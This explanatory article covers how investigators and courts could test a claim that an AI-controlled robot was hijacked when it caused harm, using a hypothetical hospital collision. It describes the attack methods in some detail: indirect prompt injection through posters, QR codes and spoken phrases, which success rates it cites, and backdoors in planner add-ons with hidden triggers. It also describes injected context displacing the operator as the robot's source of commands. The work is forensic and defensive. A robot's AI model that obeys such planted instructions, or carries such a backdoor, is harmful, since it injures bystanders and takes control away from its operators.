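# Proving that an AI-controlled robot was compromised when it did harm: logs, forensic methods and evidence in court

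## How an AI-controlled robot works and how it can be compromised

In an AI-controlled robot, a trained model rather than a step-by-step program chooses what the machine does next. Older factory robots repeat fixed movements, while the newer kind takes an order in ordinary language, views its surroundings through cameras and works out the steps itself. Usually, a large model that handles images and language makes the plan, and a lower layer turns it into movement. The lower layer may be conventional navigation software or a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and language into robot movements.

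A robot is compromised when someone without authority has altered or steered its software, model, inputs or commands. When a robot injures someone or breaks the law, the person responsible for it may claim that it was compromised. That claim may be true, but it is also convenient, and whether anyone can check it depends on how the robot reaches its decisions and what evidence each step leaves.

In an invented case, a delivery robot in a hospital leaves its route at 14:03:22 and drives into a visitor. Prosecutors charge the robot's operator, who replies that a poster in the corridor carried an instruction and the robot's model followed it. Engineers call this prompt injection, which means placing text, speech or an image where a model will take it in, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is "indirect" when it arrives in material the model processes during its task,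 such as the poster.

### One decision, from the order to the wheels

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released in July 2026, is a planner of the kind such a robot might use. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how developers stream video, audio or text into the model over the internet and declare the tools it may call, such as navigation software or a vision-language-action model. The model can also run a Google search. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how the company connected an earlier version to Spot, its four-legged robot. Its engineers gave the model a short list of actions: move between locations, take pictures, identify objects, grasp them and put them down. Spot's own software controlled the walking. The list kept the model from inventing new abilities, but the hospital robot only needed to be able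 to move between locations to hit somebody.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps a ground robot of this type and marks six places where data enter or leave the parts its owner controls. Suppose the hospital robot has the same layout, with a server in the building, a model in the cloud and a wireless link to the robot.

The trip starts when a nurse types an order to take samples to the laboratory and sends it to the server. A thief with the nurse's password could send a different order, someone on the network could add words to the nurse's order on its way to the server, or the nurse could send a harmful order. Login records and the stored text of the order would help investigators, though they show which account sent the order, not who typed it.

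The robot's cameras, microphone and distance sensors sense the corridor. Anyone who walks through can interfere at this point with a poster or a spoken sentence, which takes no computer skill. A more determined attacker could aim a laser at the distance sensor or, with long physical access, fit a device between the camera and the computer that alters the picture without touching any software. A poster will appear in the video if the robot saves video. A laser may leave conflicting readings from two sensors. Investigators can find the fitted device in the robot unless someone has removed it.

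The server then assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one decision: standing instructions, the nurse's order, images or a description of the scene, retrieved text, and earlier steps. This step makes the poster defence possible, because the order and the words on the wall end up in the same input. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) separates direct injection, where the attacker's words are in the task itself, from indirect injection, where they arrive with the robot's observations and the task stays as the user wrote it. In the indirect case, an investigator who read only the nurse's order would find nothing wrong with it. Someone with access to the server could also plant a false entry in the robot's memory days ahead, or edit the standing instructions. Such an entry may well survive the incident, perhaps with a date and an account name attached.

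The model receives the context and returns a plan. Possible suspects at this step include anyone who trained the model, adapted it for the robot or could swap it for another, and anyone who wrote the web pages it consulted. Nagaraja and colleagues draw attention to cloud models that call outside tools on the provider's side. Text from these tools can shape the plan without first passing through the hospital's server, and the provider holds any record of it. Running the model on board the robot avoids this problem, but anyone who can access the robot's storage may then be able to replace the model file.

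A program on the server, the orchestrator, translates the plan into commands and sends them to the robot by radio. An intruder on the wireless network could forge a command, and the robot's record would then contain a command that the server never sent. One weakness that Nagaraja and colleagues describe is that nothing between the user's words and the motors independently checks whether the plan makes sense.

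The motor controllers and the safety controller come last. The safety controller is a simpler mechanism that should stop the wheels when something is too close, whatever the plan. Somebody could have switched it off, or a brake or scanner could have failed. Wheel sensors, fault codes and changed settings would reveal some of this. Even if a poster explains why the model turned the robot, the hospital's operator still needs to explain why the robot failed to stop.

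### Eight causes that look alike

An investigator who has records of all these steps can look for the first step whose output does not follow from its input. For example, a command without a plan behind it suggests a problem in the network or the server, while a wrong movement after a correct command suggests one in the machinery. This method works well for some causes but badly for others.

| Cause | What happens inside the robot | Where a trace may lie |
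|---|---|---|
| Takeover (conventional hacking) | Someone uses a stolen account, altered software, forged commands or falsified sensor data | Logins, changed files, commands with no matching plan, sensors that disagree |
| Prompt injection | The model follows outside text, speech or an image as an instruction | Saved video and sound, the context, the model's stated reasoning |
| Backdoor | A chosen trigger sets off behaviour that someone trained into the model | Model files, add-on files, training data |
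| Poisoned memory or retrieved text | A false entry, planted earlier, enters the context | The stored entry, its date and its author |
| Substituted model | A different model or version makes the decision | Version records, the model file, the provider's logs |
| Harmful order from an authorised user | The robot does what a person entitled to command it asked for | The text of the order and the account |
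| Mechanical fault | The command is right and the movement is wrong | Motor and wheel data, the parts themselves |
| Ordinary model error | The model misjudges the scene, with no attacker | Normal inputs and a bad plan, often nothing more |

All eight look the same to a bystander in the corridor, who sees only that the robot turned and hit someone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. It lists a poisoned training set, a corrupted entry in the assistant's reference store, an injected prompt, a model update and a weak check on its tools as possible causes, and each fits what the clients saw. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can also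 produce the same sensor misreading.

Some causes are hard to tell apart even when investigators have the records. A prompt injection breaks no part of the machine and changes no file. If the injected instruction is written on a wall, for example, the camera records the wall correctly, the server passes on the picture, the model produces a plan and the wheels turn. A backdoor is even harder to distinguish from an ordinary error, because in both cases the model produces a harmful plan from a normal-looking context. The backdoor's trigger may be an everyday object, such as the yellow CD or blue cube in an attack described in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the robot's own sequence of past actions, which leaves no trigger in the surroundings. Investigators need to run experiments on the model to tell such causes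 apart.

Causes can also combine. CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk on humanoid robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, demonstrates an attack that subverts the robot's language model with a single sentence and then uses it to take control of the robot's software. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw that gives an attacker the same control over the G1 humanoid and other models without a prompt to the language model.

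### Demonstrations on robots

Robots can follow text written on a wall largely because engineers want them to read signs. *SignNav* (2026) presents an indoor navigation method that treats signage as "an embedded, dynamic instruction set". In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026), researchers erased the explicit directions from photographs of warning signs, leaving only words such as "DANGER", and the robot's model still identified the signs' purpose. In a project that Boston Dynamics describes, Spot followed instructions handwritten on a whiteboard. A hospital robot works better if it heeds a notice about a wet floor, but an attacker would use the same ability.

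Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz (*CHAI*, 2025) tested whether a printed sign could mislead the AI model controlling a real robotic vehicle. They placed a second vehicle in its path, so that the right decision was to stop, and scored the model's decisions on photographs of the scene, in varied light and with the obstacle in different positions. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to proceed in about 4% of tests. This rose to 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign to one side. In one example, the model's output included a warning that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, but still instructed it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

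The hospital case would be harder with InternVL, the other model in the experiment. It chose to proceed in 54% and 42% of tests with a sign, but also in 17% of tests without one. If a robot running that model passed a malicious poster and drove into someone, it might have done the same without the poster, so finding the poster would not establish what caused the collision.

The poster may also be gone. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who may show the message on a removable display and delete it afterwards. In driving tests, they found that signs in Chinese and Spanish worked, so witnesses might have seen the message without understanding it.

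Whether a printed sign can misdirect a robot depends heavily on its wording. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,670 trials on three models, using photographs of a robot arm's workspace with a printed note on the table. The arm's task was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. The notes achieved the attacker's aim in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never worked, nor did notes that only labelled a place, such as a drop zone. Notes that posed as a message from the system, the operator or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers phrased the robot's task. If the hospital poster turns out to have been a plain arrow to the flu clinic,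 these results count against the operator.

They also suggest checking the explanation that the model wrote alongside its plan, which mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. If the robot's model writes such explanations and its server keeps them, one that never refers to the poster would weaken the operator's story. A mention is weaker evidence, because a model can mention a note without obeying it. GPT-4o complied in 77% of the cases where it mentioned a note, and Qwen in only 21%. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the rates may be different for newer ones.

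At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, behave aggressively without breaking into its controller, stealing a password or changing its software. According to Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a Russian news report on the talk, the team used two current models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and the only inputs were the robot's own camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby could make the robot more aggressive. A QR code with an instruction to run up to a person and jump changed its behaviour markedly. BT6 also reported cases in which the planted context replaced the operator as the source of commands, or made the robot ignore or delay later orders. The team found a function named attack_people() in the robot's software, and a command that switches off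 obstacle avoidance, which is relevant to why a robot might fail to stop. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration supports the claim that this can happen but doesn't show how often.

In a similar test at Binghamton University in New York State, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) trained backdoors with hidden triggers into robot planners built on seven language models. Their paper, *MuTRAP*, has been accepted for a robotics conference in 2026. When a request contained a trigger word, the planners produced the full harmful plan in 97% to 100% of tests. Without the trigger word, they produced safe, normal plans in more than 99% of tests, so an owner would have no reason to suspect a problem during routine use. The team then ran a compromised planner on a real robot, a UR5e arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. When asked to serve an apple in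 a request that included the trigger word, the robot carried out a plan that ended in cutting the toy hand. This was a single demonstration with no success rate, and the percentages above are for written plans.

The researchers altered only a small set of add-on parameters that adapts a general model to a robot's job, so an examiner who verified only the large model, which was unchanged, would miss the backdoor. Backdoors can also misfire, so a badly made one could injure someone without an attacker triggering it. When the team built a backdoor with ten triggers picked by hand, as earlier attacks had done, ordinary words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. The team's own method for selecting triggers cut that to 2.5%. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) reports that Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers the threat practical because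 many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may take one from a third party.

None of these studies, surveys and news reports describes an injury or offence in the field that anyone has traced to prompt injection of a robot. The operator in the hospital case would be asking a court to accept the first such case. The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that none has occurred, because investigators would have little to trace one with if the robot saved neither its video nor its context.

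## What has to be proved, and how courts have tested claims of hacking

The operator's defence in the hospital case mixes three questions. The first is what happened, which is established from records of where the robot was at 14:03:22, what its camera recorded and which commands reached the wheels. The second is what caused it, and experts must decide between an injected instruction, a stolen account, a failed brake and other possible causes. The third is who is legally responsible. On the same facts, a criminal court can acquit the operator and a civil court can still order someone to compensate the visitor.

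### Could be, was, and caused

An expert who reports on the cause may find that the robot could be compromised, that it was compromised, or that the compromise caused this act at this time. These findings differ greatly in strength. The printed signs that misled a robotic vehicle at Santa Cruz, and BT6's work on the Unitree robot dog, support only the first finding, which could be equally true of a robot that nobody had tampered with.

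American courts have also had to distinguish evidence that an ordinary computer could be compromised from evidence that it was. *Technical Soddi Defenses* (Steel, 2014) reviews ten years of cases in which the accused blamed malicious software or an unknown intruder ("SODDI" stands for "some other dude did it"). In *United States v. Gardner* (2012), the defendant blamed his brother or a virus for illegal images on the family computer. His expert showed that the computer could be compromised, but only speculation suggested that an outsider had broken in, so the judge excluded the parts of the expert's report that dealt with hacking.

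In an Arizona case against a teenager, Matthew Bandy, a defence expert found what she took to be a Trojan horse, a program that looks harmless but hides a harmful function. A later examination showed that the computer did contain malicious software, but that it had not caused the offence, because it had arrived after the dates of the offence and could not secretly download the images at issue.

Julie Amero, a substitute teacher in Connecticut, had better evidence that software was responsible. A jury convicted her after pornographic advertisements appeared on a classroom computer. Independent experts then found advertising software on it that opened windows related to the sites a user visited. They also found that the pages had loaded in such quick succession that a program had probably fetched them. The court set the conviction aside because the trial had relied on false information, and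 Amero later pleaded to one count of disorderly conduct.

Investigators of a robot need to show the same two things, that the compromise could have caused the harm and that it happened beforehand. If a stranger logged in to the hospital's server three weeks before the collision, the server was compromised, but that doesn't explain the collision until someone finds how the login could have affected the robot's movement. If investigators suspect that text on a poster changed the robot's plan, they need to show that the words were in the camera's view and in the model's context before the change.

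### The criminal burden, and the fault an offence requires

In a criminal trial in England or the United States, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. English judges usually tell jurors that they must be sure. An operator who claims that someone hijacked the robot needs some evidence of it, such as a photograph of the poster or a witness who read it, but does not have to prove it. Without such evidence, a judge will not normally ask the jury to consider the possibility. Once the operator has met this requirement, called the evidential burden, the prosecution has to disprove the hijacking.

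American states may require defendants to prove certain separate defences, such as insanity. But an operator who denies giving the order or intending the harm is disputing part of the offence itself, which the prosecution must prove.

What a hijacking does for the operator depends on the state of mind that the offence requires.

| What the offence requires | What the prosecution must show about the operator | What a proven hijacking does |
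|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | Meant the robot to hit someone, or knew that it would | Usually defeats the charge, unless the operator arranged the hijacking |
| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk and took it anyway | Defeats the charge only if the operator did not know of that risk |
| Negligence | Fell below the required standard of care, by a wide margin for the gravest offences | Fails if a careful operator would have closed the weakness |
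| No fault | Did, or was responsible for, the prohibited act | Leaves only the argument that the act was not the operator's |

English workplace law partly reverses the burden of proof. An employer that exposes visitors to risk commits an offence under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 unless it proves that it could not reasonably have done more. A hospital facing that charge would have to justify its precautions against planted signs, not just show that a sign fooled the robot.

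A hijacking defence can help prove that the person who raises it was reckless. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American criminal liability for generative AI, draws on older cases about people in charge of dangerous things. In one, Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. The California Supreme Court held that the murder charge required her to be aware that her conduct endangered another person's life, but did not require an intention to kill.

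Prosecutors have found such awareness harder to prove against companies. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the fuel tank of its Pinto car, although the prosecution argued that executives knew of the flaw. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streamed programme. The hospital operator resembles that driver, or Knoller, more than Ford's executives. If the robot's maker had twice warned the operator that printed signs could redirect the robot, and the operator had never installed the update the maker offered, proof that the poster caused the collision would also prove that the ignored risk was real.

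### Civil claims in California and England

The visitor can also sue. Under American negligence law, a claimant must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more than 50% likely to be true, according to the legal publication Lawfare. English civil courts use the same threshold, called the "balance of probabilities". If the evidence put the chance of a hijacking at one in three, a civil judge would proceed as if no hijacking had happened. A criminal jury, however, could hardly be sure the operator was guilty of a charge that would fail if the robot had been hijacked.

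California has removed one defence from such lawsuits. Under Assembly Bill 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). They may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes the bill as a guardrail for civil cases, so it would not affect the operator's criminal trial. According to a California Legislature analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

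A hijacking defence should still be available under the statute, because it blames another person rather than the machine's autonomy. The defence is easiest to make after a takeover, because if an intruder forged the command that turned the wheels, the turn did not come from the robot's model. Prompt injection is harder, because the model did produce the turn, in response to the poster. The visitor's lawyers could reply that the operator is describing an autonomous AI error and that the poster was incidental. To rebut this, the operator would need evidence that somebody placed an instruction on the poster and that the robot would have kept to its route without it. If the poster was only an arrow to the flu clinic, there is no wrongdoer to share the blame, and the operator is left with the argument the statute forbids, that the AI acted autonomously.

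Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, likewise reads the statute as barring autonomy only as a standalone defence. Yao would have courts use the log of exchanges between user and system as the main evidence, to find the point where the system departed from what the user had authorised. In the hospital, the nurse authorised a trip to the laboratory, so a court would look for the first log entry that directed the robot elsewhere.

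English law has no equivalent statute, but in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published an influential statement on who is liable in English private law when AI causes harm. The statement does not bind courts, and it deals only with liability for harm that a person did not intend to cause. It therefore does not cover the liability of whoever put up the poster in order to hurt someone, or the criminal charge against the operator.

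On causation, the Taskforce starts with the ordinary "but for" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's act or omission. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that this is difficult to apply to AI because a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what it would otherwise have done. In the hospital case, the test applies to both the hijacking and the operator's own lapse. For the hijacking, the question is whether the robot would have turned if the wall had been blank. For the lapse, it is whether the robot would have turned, or failed to stop, if the operator had installed the update. The answer to both could be no, in which case both were "but for" causes of the harm.

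*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) sets out the Taskforce's remedies for gaps in the evidence. A court may view the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach caused the gap. Experts may also fill a gap with evidence "obtained through experimentation", which for a robot would mean rerunning the recorded decision with and without the poster. If science cannot provide the answer, a court might accept proof that the defendant's breach materially increased the risk, as the House of Lords did for asbestos victims in *Fairchild* (2002). If several parties' breaches combine to cause a single injury, it may be enough to prove that one party materially contributed to it. The Taskforce added this last route after consultation (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). It might suit a collision in which lapses by the operator, the robot's maker and a maintenance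 firm all played a part.

For a hijacking defence, the Taskforce's most important distinction is between harm that an AI causes autonomously and harm that results from misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a bad actor misuses the AI, the developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The Taskforce compares them to the maker of a knife, who is not generally liable for a stabbing.

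An English operator who proves a hijacking may therefore go from probably liable to probably not liable, while proving only that the model made a mistake may prove the claimant's case. This gives operators a strong incentive to plead a hijacking. The exception for preventable misuse limits the benefit, because researchers have published the printed-sign attacks and a deployer can no longer easily call them unforeseeable.

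Some English claims avoid the dispute. Hospitals owe their patients, and employers their staff, a duty they cannot delegate, and the Taskforce thinks they are likely to be liable for AI harm even if they were not negligent themselves. The injured visitor is neither a patient nor an employee, so this argument would be harder for the visitor than for an injured nurse. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, adds that strict liability for defective products, which requires no fault, already applies where AI is built into a physical machine such as a robot, though the visitor would still have to show a defect.

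### The Trojan horse defence

For more than twenty years, defendants in criminal courts have claimed that somebody else controlled their computer. This became known as the Trojan horse defence, and most of the early cases were English. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2005) traces it to Karl Schofield, whom prosecutors had charged over 14 indecent images of children. An expert found a Trojan on Schofield's computer and concluded that it was responsible for the images. In April 2003 the prosecutors accepted this and dropped the case.

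Julian Green's case ended similarly a few months later, but for a different reason. A defence expert found eleven Trojans on a computer that held 172 images. Green was acquitted after the prosecutor, who rejected the expert's conclusions, offered no evidence. Poor custody of the computer had left doubts about its history, so the Crown could not show who had downloaded the images.

Brenner and colleagues also describe how, in August 2003, an Alabama jury acquitted Eugene Pitts, an accountant who blamed a virus for errors in his tax returns. An English jury first considered the defence two months later, in *R v Caffrey*. In September 2001 a flood of internet traffic had disabled the web systems of the Port of Houston in Texas, and both sides agreed that it came from the home computer of Aaron Caffrey, an English teenager. The prosecution said Caffrey was aiming at another chat-room user who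 had insulted Americans. His girlfriend was American, and parts of the attack program were dedicated to her. Caffrey said hackers had taken over his computer with a Trojan and planted the evidence. Examiners found attack tools on the machine but no Trojan. The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003) reported that the case depended on whether a Trojan could erase itself, as the defence argued. The prosecution's expert testified that no such technology existed. The jury acquitted Caffrey after three hours.

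The expert, Neil Barrett, had hoped to show that an intruder would have left traces. "It's difficult to prove something hasn't happened," he said afterwards. SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004) found it hard to avoid the conclusion that the evidence had confused the jury, and a reporter who attended the first week of the trial blamed the jargon. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, so both explanations are guesses, and the jurors may simply have understood that they had to be sure of guilt.

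Barrett also warned that the verdict would lead to many more such defences. Brenner and colleagues suggested that the early success might be temporary and reflect the public's unfamiliarity with computers, and the American record supports them. Steel found no published acquittal in the United States over the following decade in a criminal case where this was the main defence. Where it helped defendants bargain, either the prosecution's forensic work was poor or there was political pressure to settle. The defence was far more successful in civil copyright suits. People whose internet connections had carried pirated files argued that a stranger could have used their Wi-Fi, and this argument effectively ended mass claims against unnamed downloaders.

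Bowles and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *The first 10 years of the Trojan Horse defence*, examined court cases from around the world and concluded that this defence had become common among people accused of computer crime. The cases they list, from April 2003 to April 2012, had mixed results. The list is of little practical help to investigators because it does not describe the forensic techniques behind the verdicts. Such reviews also cannot provide a reliable success rate, since most criminal cases go unreported.

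### *R v F*, step by step

Ali (2025), in *R v F (2025)*, gives a detailed forensic account of a recent English prosecution. F's iPhone and Android phone contained indecent images of children, and he said that someone had hacked the devices. Junade Ali was the expert witness on hacking, so the account comes from a participant.

Ali first considered on paper whether the hacking F alleged was feasible. F's lawyers pointed to a phone bill that showed data use on a day when F was apparently in police custody. Ali explained that networks add up small amounts of background traffic and bill them together. The defence also relied on warnings that F's passwords had leaked, but some of the images were in an app that required control of a phone number, which a stolen password would not give. To break into the phones themselves, an intruder would have needed previously unknown flaws in two different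 operating systems, and such flaws have a market price in the millions of dollars.

Ali then examined copies of both phones for indicators of compromise, the traces that known attacks leave. He searched by hand and with the Mobile Verification Toolkit, software that Amnesty International built to detect spyware. The toolkit's alerts on the iPhone all concerned small icons that a browser saves from websites, and Ali concluded that F had been reading about security and monitoring tools. Neither phone showed signs that anyone had removed its built-in restrictions. He found no backdoor on the iPhone and no suspicious app permissions on the Android phone.

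A search that finds nothing cannot rule out an intruder who leaves no known trace, and nobody had captured the phones' working memory at the time. Ali therefore investigated how the files had arrived. Most were in the storage that the messaging app Telegram uses for temporary copies. F had asked to join a Telegram group and was admitted, and the app then automatically downloaded what other members posted. These downloads explained the large number of files without an intruder.

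The court required Ali to meet the police detective who had first examined the phones. The two signed a joint statement fully accepting each other's findings, and the lawyers on both sides turned Ali's conclusions into agreed facts for the jury. At the trial in late 2025, F accepted that no one had hacked him and said that friends had used his phones while he was intoxicated. The prosecutor suggested to him that he changed his story each time a defence failed.

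Ali had written that F probably copied some images on purpose, but that the app had downloaded the vast majority without F intending it. The jurors then asked to what extent they had to be sure of intent. The judge told them that, to convict on each count, they must be sure F had meant to download at least one image in the relevant category. They convicted him on every count less than an hour later.

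In *Caffrey*, the jury had to decide a technical dispute about whether a self-erasing Trojan could exist. In *R v F*, the experts had settled the technical question before trial, so the jury could concentrate on what the defendant meant to do.

### What carries over to a robot

An expert in the hospital case could also do a paper review, but couldn't rely on its best argument, the price of the attack. Ali could point to what it costs to break into two modern phones, whereas a printed poster costs almost nothing and needs no flaw in the software. The expert would instead have to ask whether the camera faced the wall, whether the robot's model reads text at all, and whether the alleged route fits the act. The last check works as it did with F's leaked passwords. For example, a poster can't explain a command that reached the wheels without any plan from the model.

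Searching for indicators of compromise can help rebut a claim of takeover, because stolen accounts and altered software can leave traces on a robot as they do on a phone. A clean result proves very little against a claim of prompt injection. For example, a scan for malicious files would have found nothing after BT6's attack on the robot dog. A prosecutor who told the jury that the hospital robot was free of malware would therefore not rebut the operator's claim of prompt injection.

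Ali's account of how the files arrived is the step most worth copying. The equivalent for the robot would be a timed sequence of events, from the nurse's order to the collision, that explains the turn whether or not an attacker was involved. This would be harder to construct, because Telegram saves files by a fixed rule that anyone can test, while a model's response to a corridor scene may vary from one run to the next. A finding that nobody hijacked the robot would also leave the operator's state of mind unresolved, as a similar finding did in F's case, because the model may have made an error that nobody intended.

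Experts for both sides can produce a joint statement if they can examine the same material. Ali and the detective worked from copies of two phones held by the police. Part of the robot's record may belong to the company that runs its model in the cloud, and the defence expert may never see it.

In one respect, a prosecutor can rebut a claim about a poster more easily than Caffrey's claim about a Trojan. A program that controls a computer might erase itself and edit the logs, but a poster's words can affect the model only by entering its context, and taking the poster down does not remove them from a saved copy. If the hospital kept the complete, unaltered context for 14:03:22, experts can search it for an instruction. They may also have to test the model, because an image can contain an instruction that people do not notice. If the hospital kept nothing, the prosecution faces Barrett's difficulty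 again.

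## What the robot should record, and what the law requires it to record

The people who set up the hospital robot chose what it and its server would save long before the collision, and this limited what anyone could later prove about the collision. Engineers mostly keep logs to find faults and measure performance. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any records generated in using an AI system, which can include inputs, outputs, replies from outside tools, and metadata such as times and error codes. A robot that saved only the times and error codes would have a log, but nobody could learn from it what was written on a poster.

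### The records that could decide the hospital case

Eleven kinds of record bear on the operator's claim.

| Record | What to save | What it can show about the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Raw camera frames and audio | Original pictures and sound, before resizing or filtering, with the time of capture | Whether the poster was in view and legible, and whether anyone spoke to the robot |
| Full context | Everything the model received for each decision, images included | Whether the poster's words, or a note about them, reached the model |
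| Model version and settings | The exact version, any add-on files, and the settings that control randomness | Which model made the decision |
| Model output | The complete reply, with any explanation | Whether the model planned the turn |
| Tool calls | Each request to outside software and each reply | Whether a web page, map or stored note supplied the instruction |
| Motion commands | Every command to the wheels, with its sender | Whether the turn followed from the plan |
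| Motor feedback | Wheel speed, position and electric current | Whether the wheels obeyed the command |
| Safety-controller events | Stops, overrides, faults, changed limits and scanner readings | Why the robot did not stop for the visitor |
| Logins | Account, device and time, for successes as well as failures | Who could have changed the robot's orders or settings |
| Software updates | Versions before and after, and who approved the change | Whether someone altered the software, and whether the operator installed the maker's fix |
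| Network connections | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Whether an unknown machine was in contact with the robot or server |

A missing log entry is evidence that an event didn't happen only if the system would have recorded that event. If the server records every login and shows none that day, a stolen password becomes an unlikely explanation. But if it records only failed attempts, an empty log doesn't help rule out a stolen password, because a login with the correct password would leave no entry.

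*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, adds permissions to the list of things worth logging. In the hospital, a record of permissions would show whether the operator had let the model leave its route without asking anyone, which is relevant both to what caused the harm and to whether the operator took enough care.

Running the model on the hospital's own hardware does not guarantee better records. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined the traces left by popular programs for running models locally. It recommends that vendors such as Ollama and LM Studio offer an optional forensic mode that keeps a single secure log of logins, model loading, requests, full prompts and responses. A hospital would have to check whether its software has such a mode and whether it is switched on.

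### Why the context matters most for prompt injection

Video can show that the poster hung on the wall, but not that its words reached the model. The server may send the model only one frame in fifty, or shrink each frame until small print becomes illegible. In some robots, a separate program first describes the scene in words, such as "corridor, two people, notice on left wall". If the planner received only that description, the operator's account is wrong, however clearly the video shows the poster. The model's context may also contain an instruction that no camera recorded, such as one from a web page or a stored note.

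The server needs to save the context exactly as it sent it, because investigators cannot reliably rebuild it later from its parts. By then somebody may have edited the standing instructions, the map may have changed, and a search may return different text. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging built into an agent's own software from logging that intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway. In the hospital, a recorder placed where the server sends each request to the cloud model would save the finished context, including anything an intruder inserted while the server was assembling it. The hospital would still need the provider's logs for text from tools on the provider's side.

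The context is among the first things to disappear. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list it, along with the contents of the processor's memory, as short-lived evidence that systems rarely keep. Often a line such as "14:03:20, planner called, 7,912 tokens, success" remains (a token is a word or part of a word). Wang and colleagues do not count such an entry as a record of input and result, because it has an identifier, a time and a status but no content. The token count might still offer a clue. If the robot's contexts normally run to about 7,600 tokens, the extra 300 would suggest that something had added text, though a busy corridor might also make the context longer.

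### Why the clocks must agree

The robot, the server, the cloud provider, the nurse's terminal and the hospital's security cameras each have their own clock. Suppose the server logs the model's plan at 14:03:21.0 and the robot logs the command to turn at 14:03:20.2. The command seems to come before the plan, as it might if an intruder had forged it. But if the robot's clock was 1.5 seconds slow, the command came 0.7 seconds after the plan. Nobody would notice an error this small in daily use, but it could lead investigators to conclude wrongly that someone had taken over the robot.

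Devices on a local network can set their clocks from a common source and usually stay within a few milliseconds of one another. They should log each correction, because a clock that is right when an examiner tests it may have been wrong when the harm occurred. The log should also record separately when each image was captured and when it arrived, because an image may reach the recorder, and then the model, noticeably later than it was captured.

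Investigators depend less on clocks when related log entries share an identifier. Some of the tracing tools that Wang and colleagues review link each step to the step that started it. If every wheel command carried the number of the plan that produced it, an investigator could match the two even if the robot's clocks disagreed.

### An illustrative storage budget

Storage is the usual reason for keeping less data. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a real hospital. They assume one robot working 12 hours a day and count six months as 183 days.

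| Data | Assumption | Per hour | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Four cameras at 5 megabits per second each | 9 GB | 20 TB |
| Motion commands | 500 per second, 200 bytes each | 360 MB | 0.8 TB |
| Context, text only | 8,000 tokens every two seconds, four bytes per token | 58 MB | 0.13 TB |
| Pictures sent to the model | One 200-kilobyte picture every two seconds | 360 MB | 0.8 TB |

Four cameras together produce 20 megabits (2.5 megabytes) of video per second, or 9 GB an hour. The text in the model's context takes up only about 58 MB an hour, at 32 kilobytes per decision and 1,800 decisions an hour. But if the model takes in images directly, the poster's words may appear only in a picture, and saving the text alone would lose them. With the pictures included, the context needs about 418 MB an hour, less than 5% of the space for the video.

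Sending the data can be harder than storing it. *Black Block Recorder*, a 2019 conference talk by White and Caiazza on tamper-resistant logs for robots, lists limited energy, finite memory and unreliable networks among the constraints on a mobile robot's recorder. Twenty hospital robots sending all their video to a server would need 400 megabits per second of wireless capacity. The context does not have to be sent, because the server already has it.

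### Continuous recording, rolling buffers and hashes

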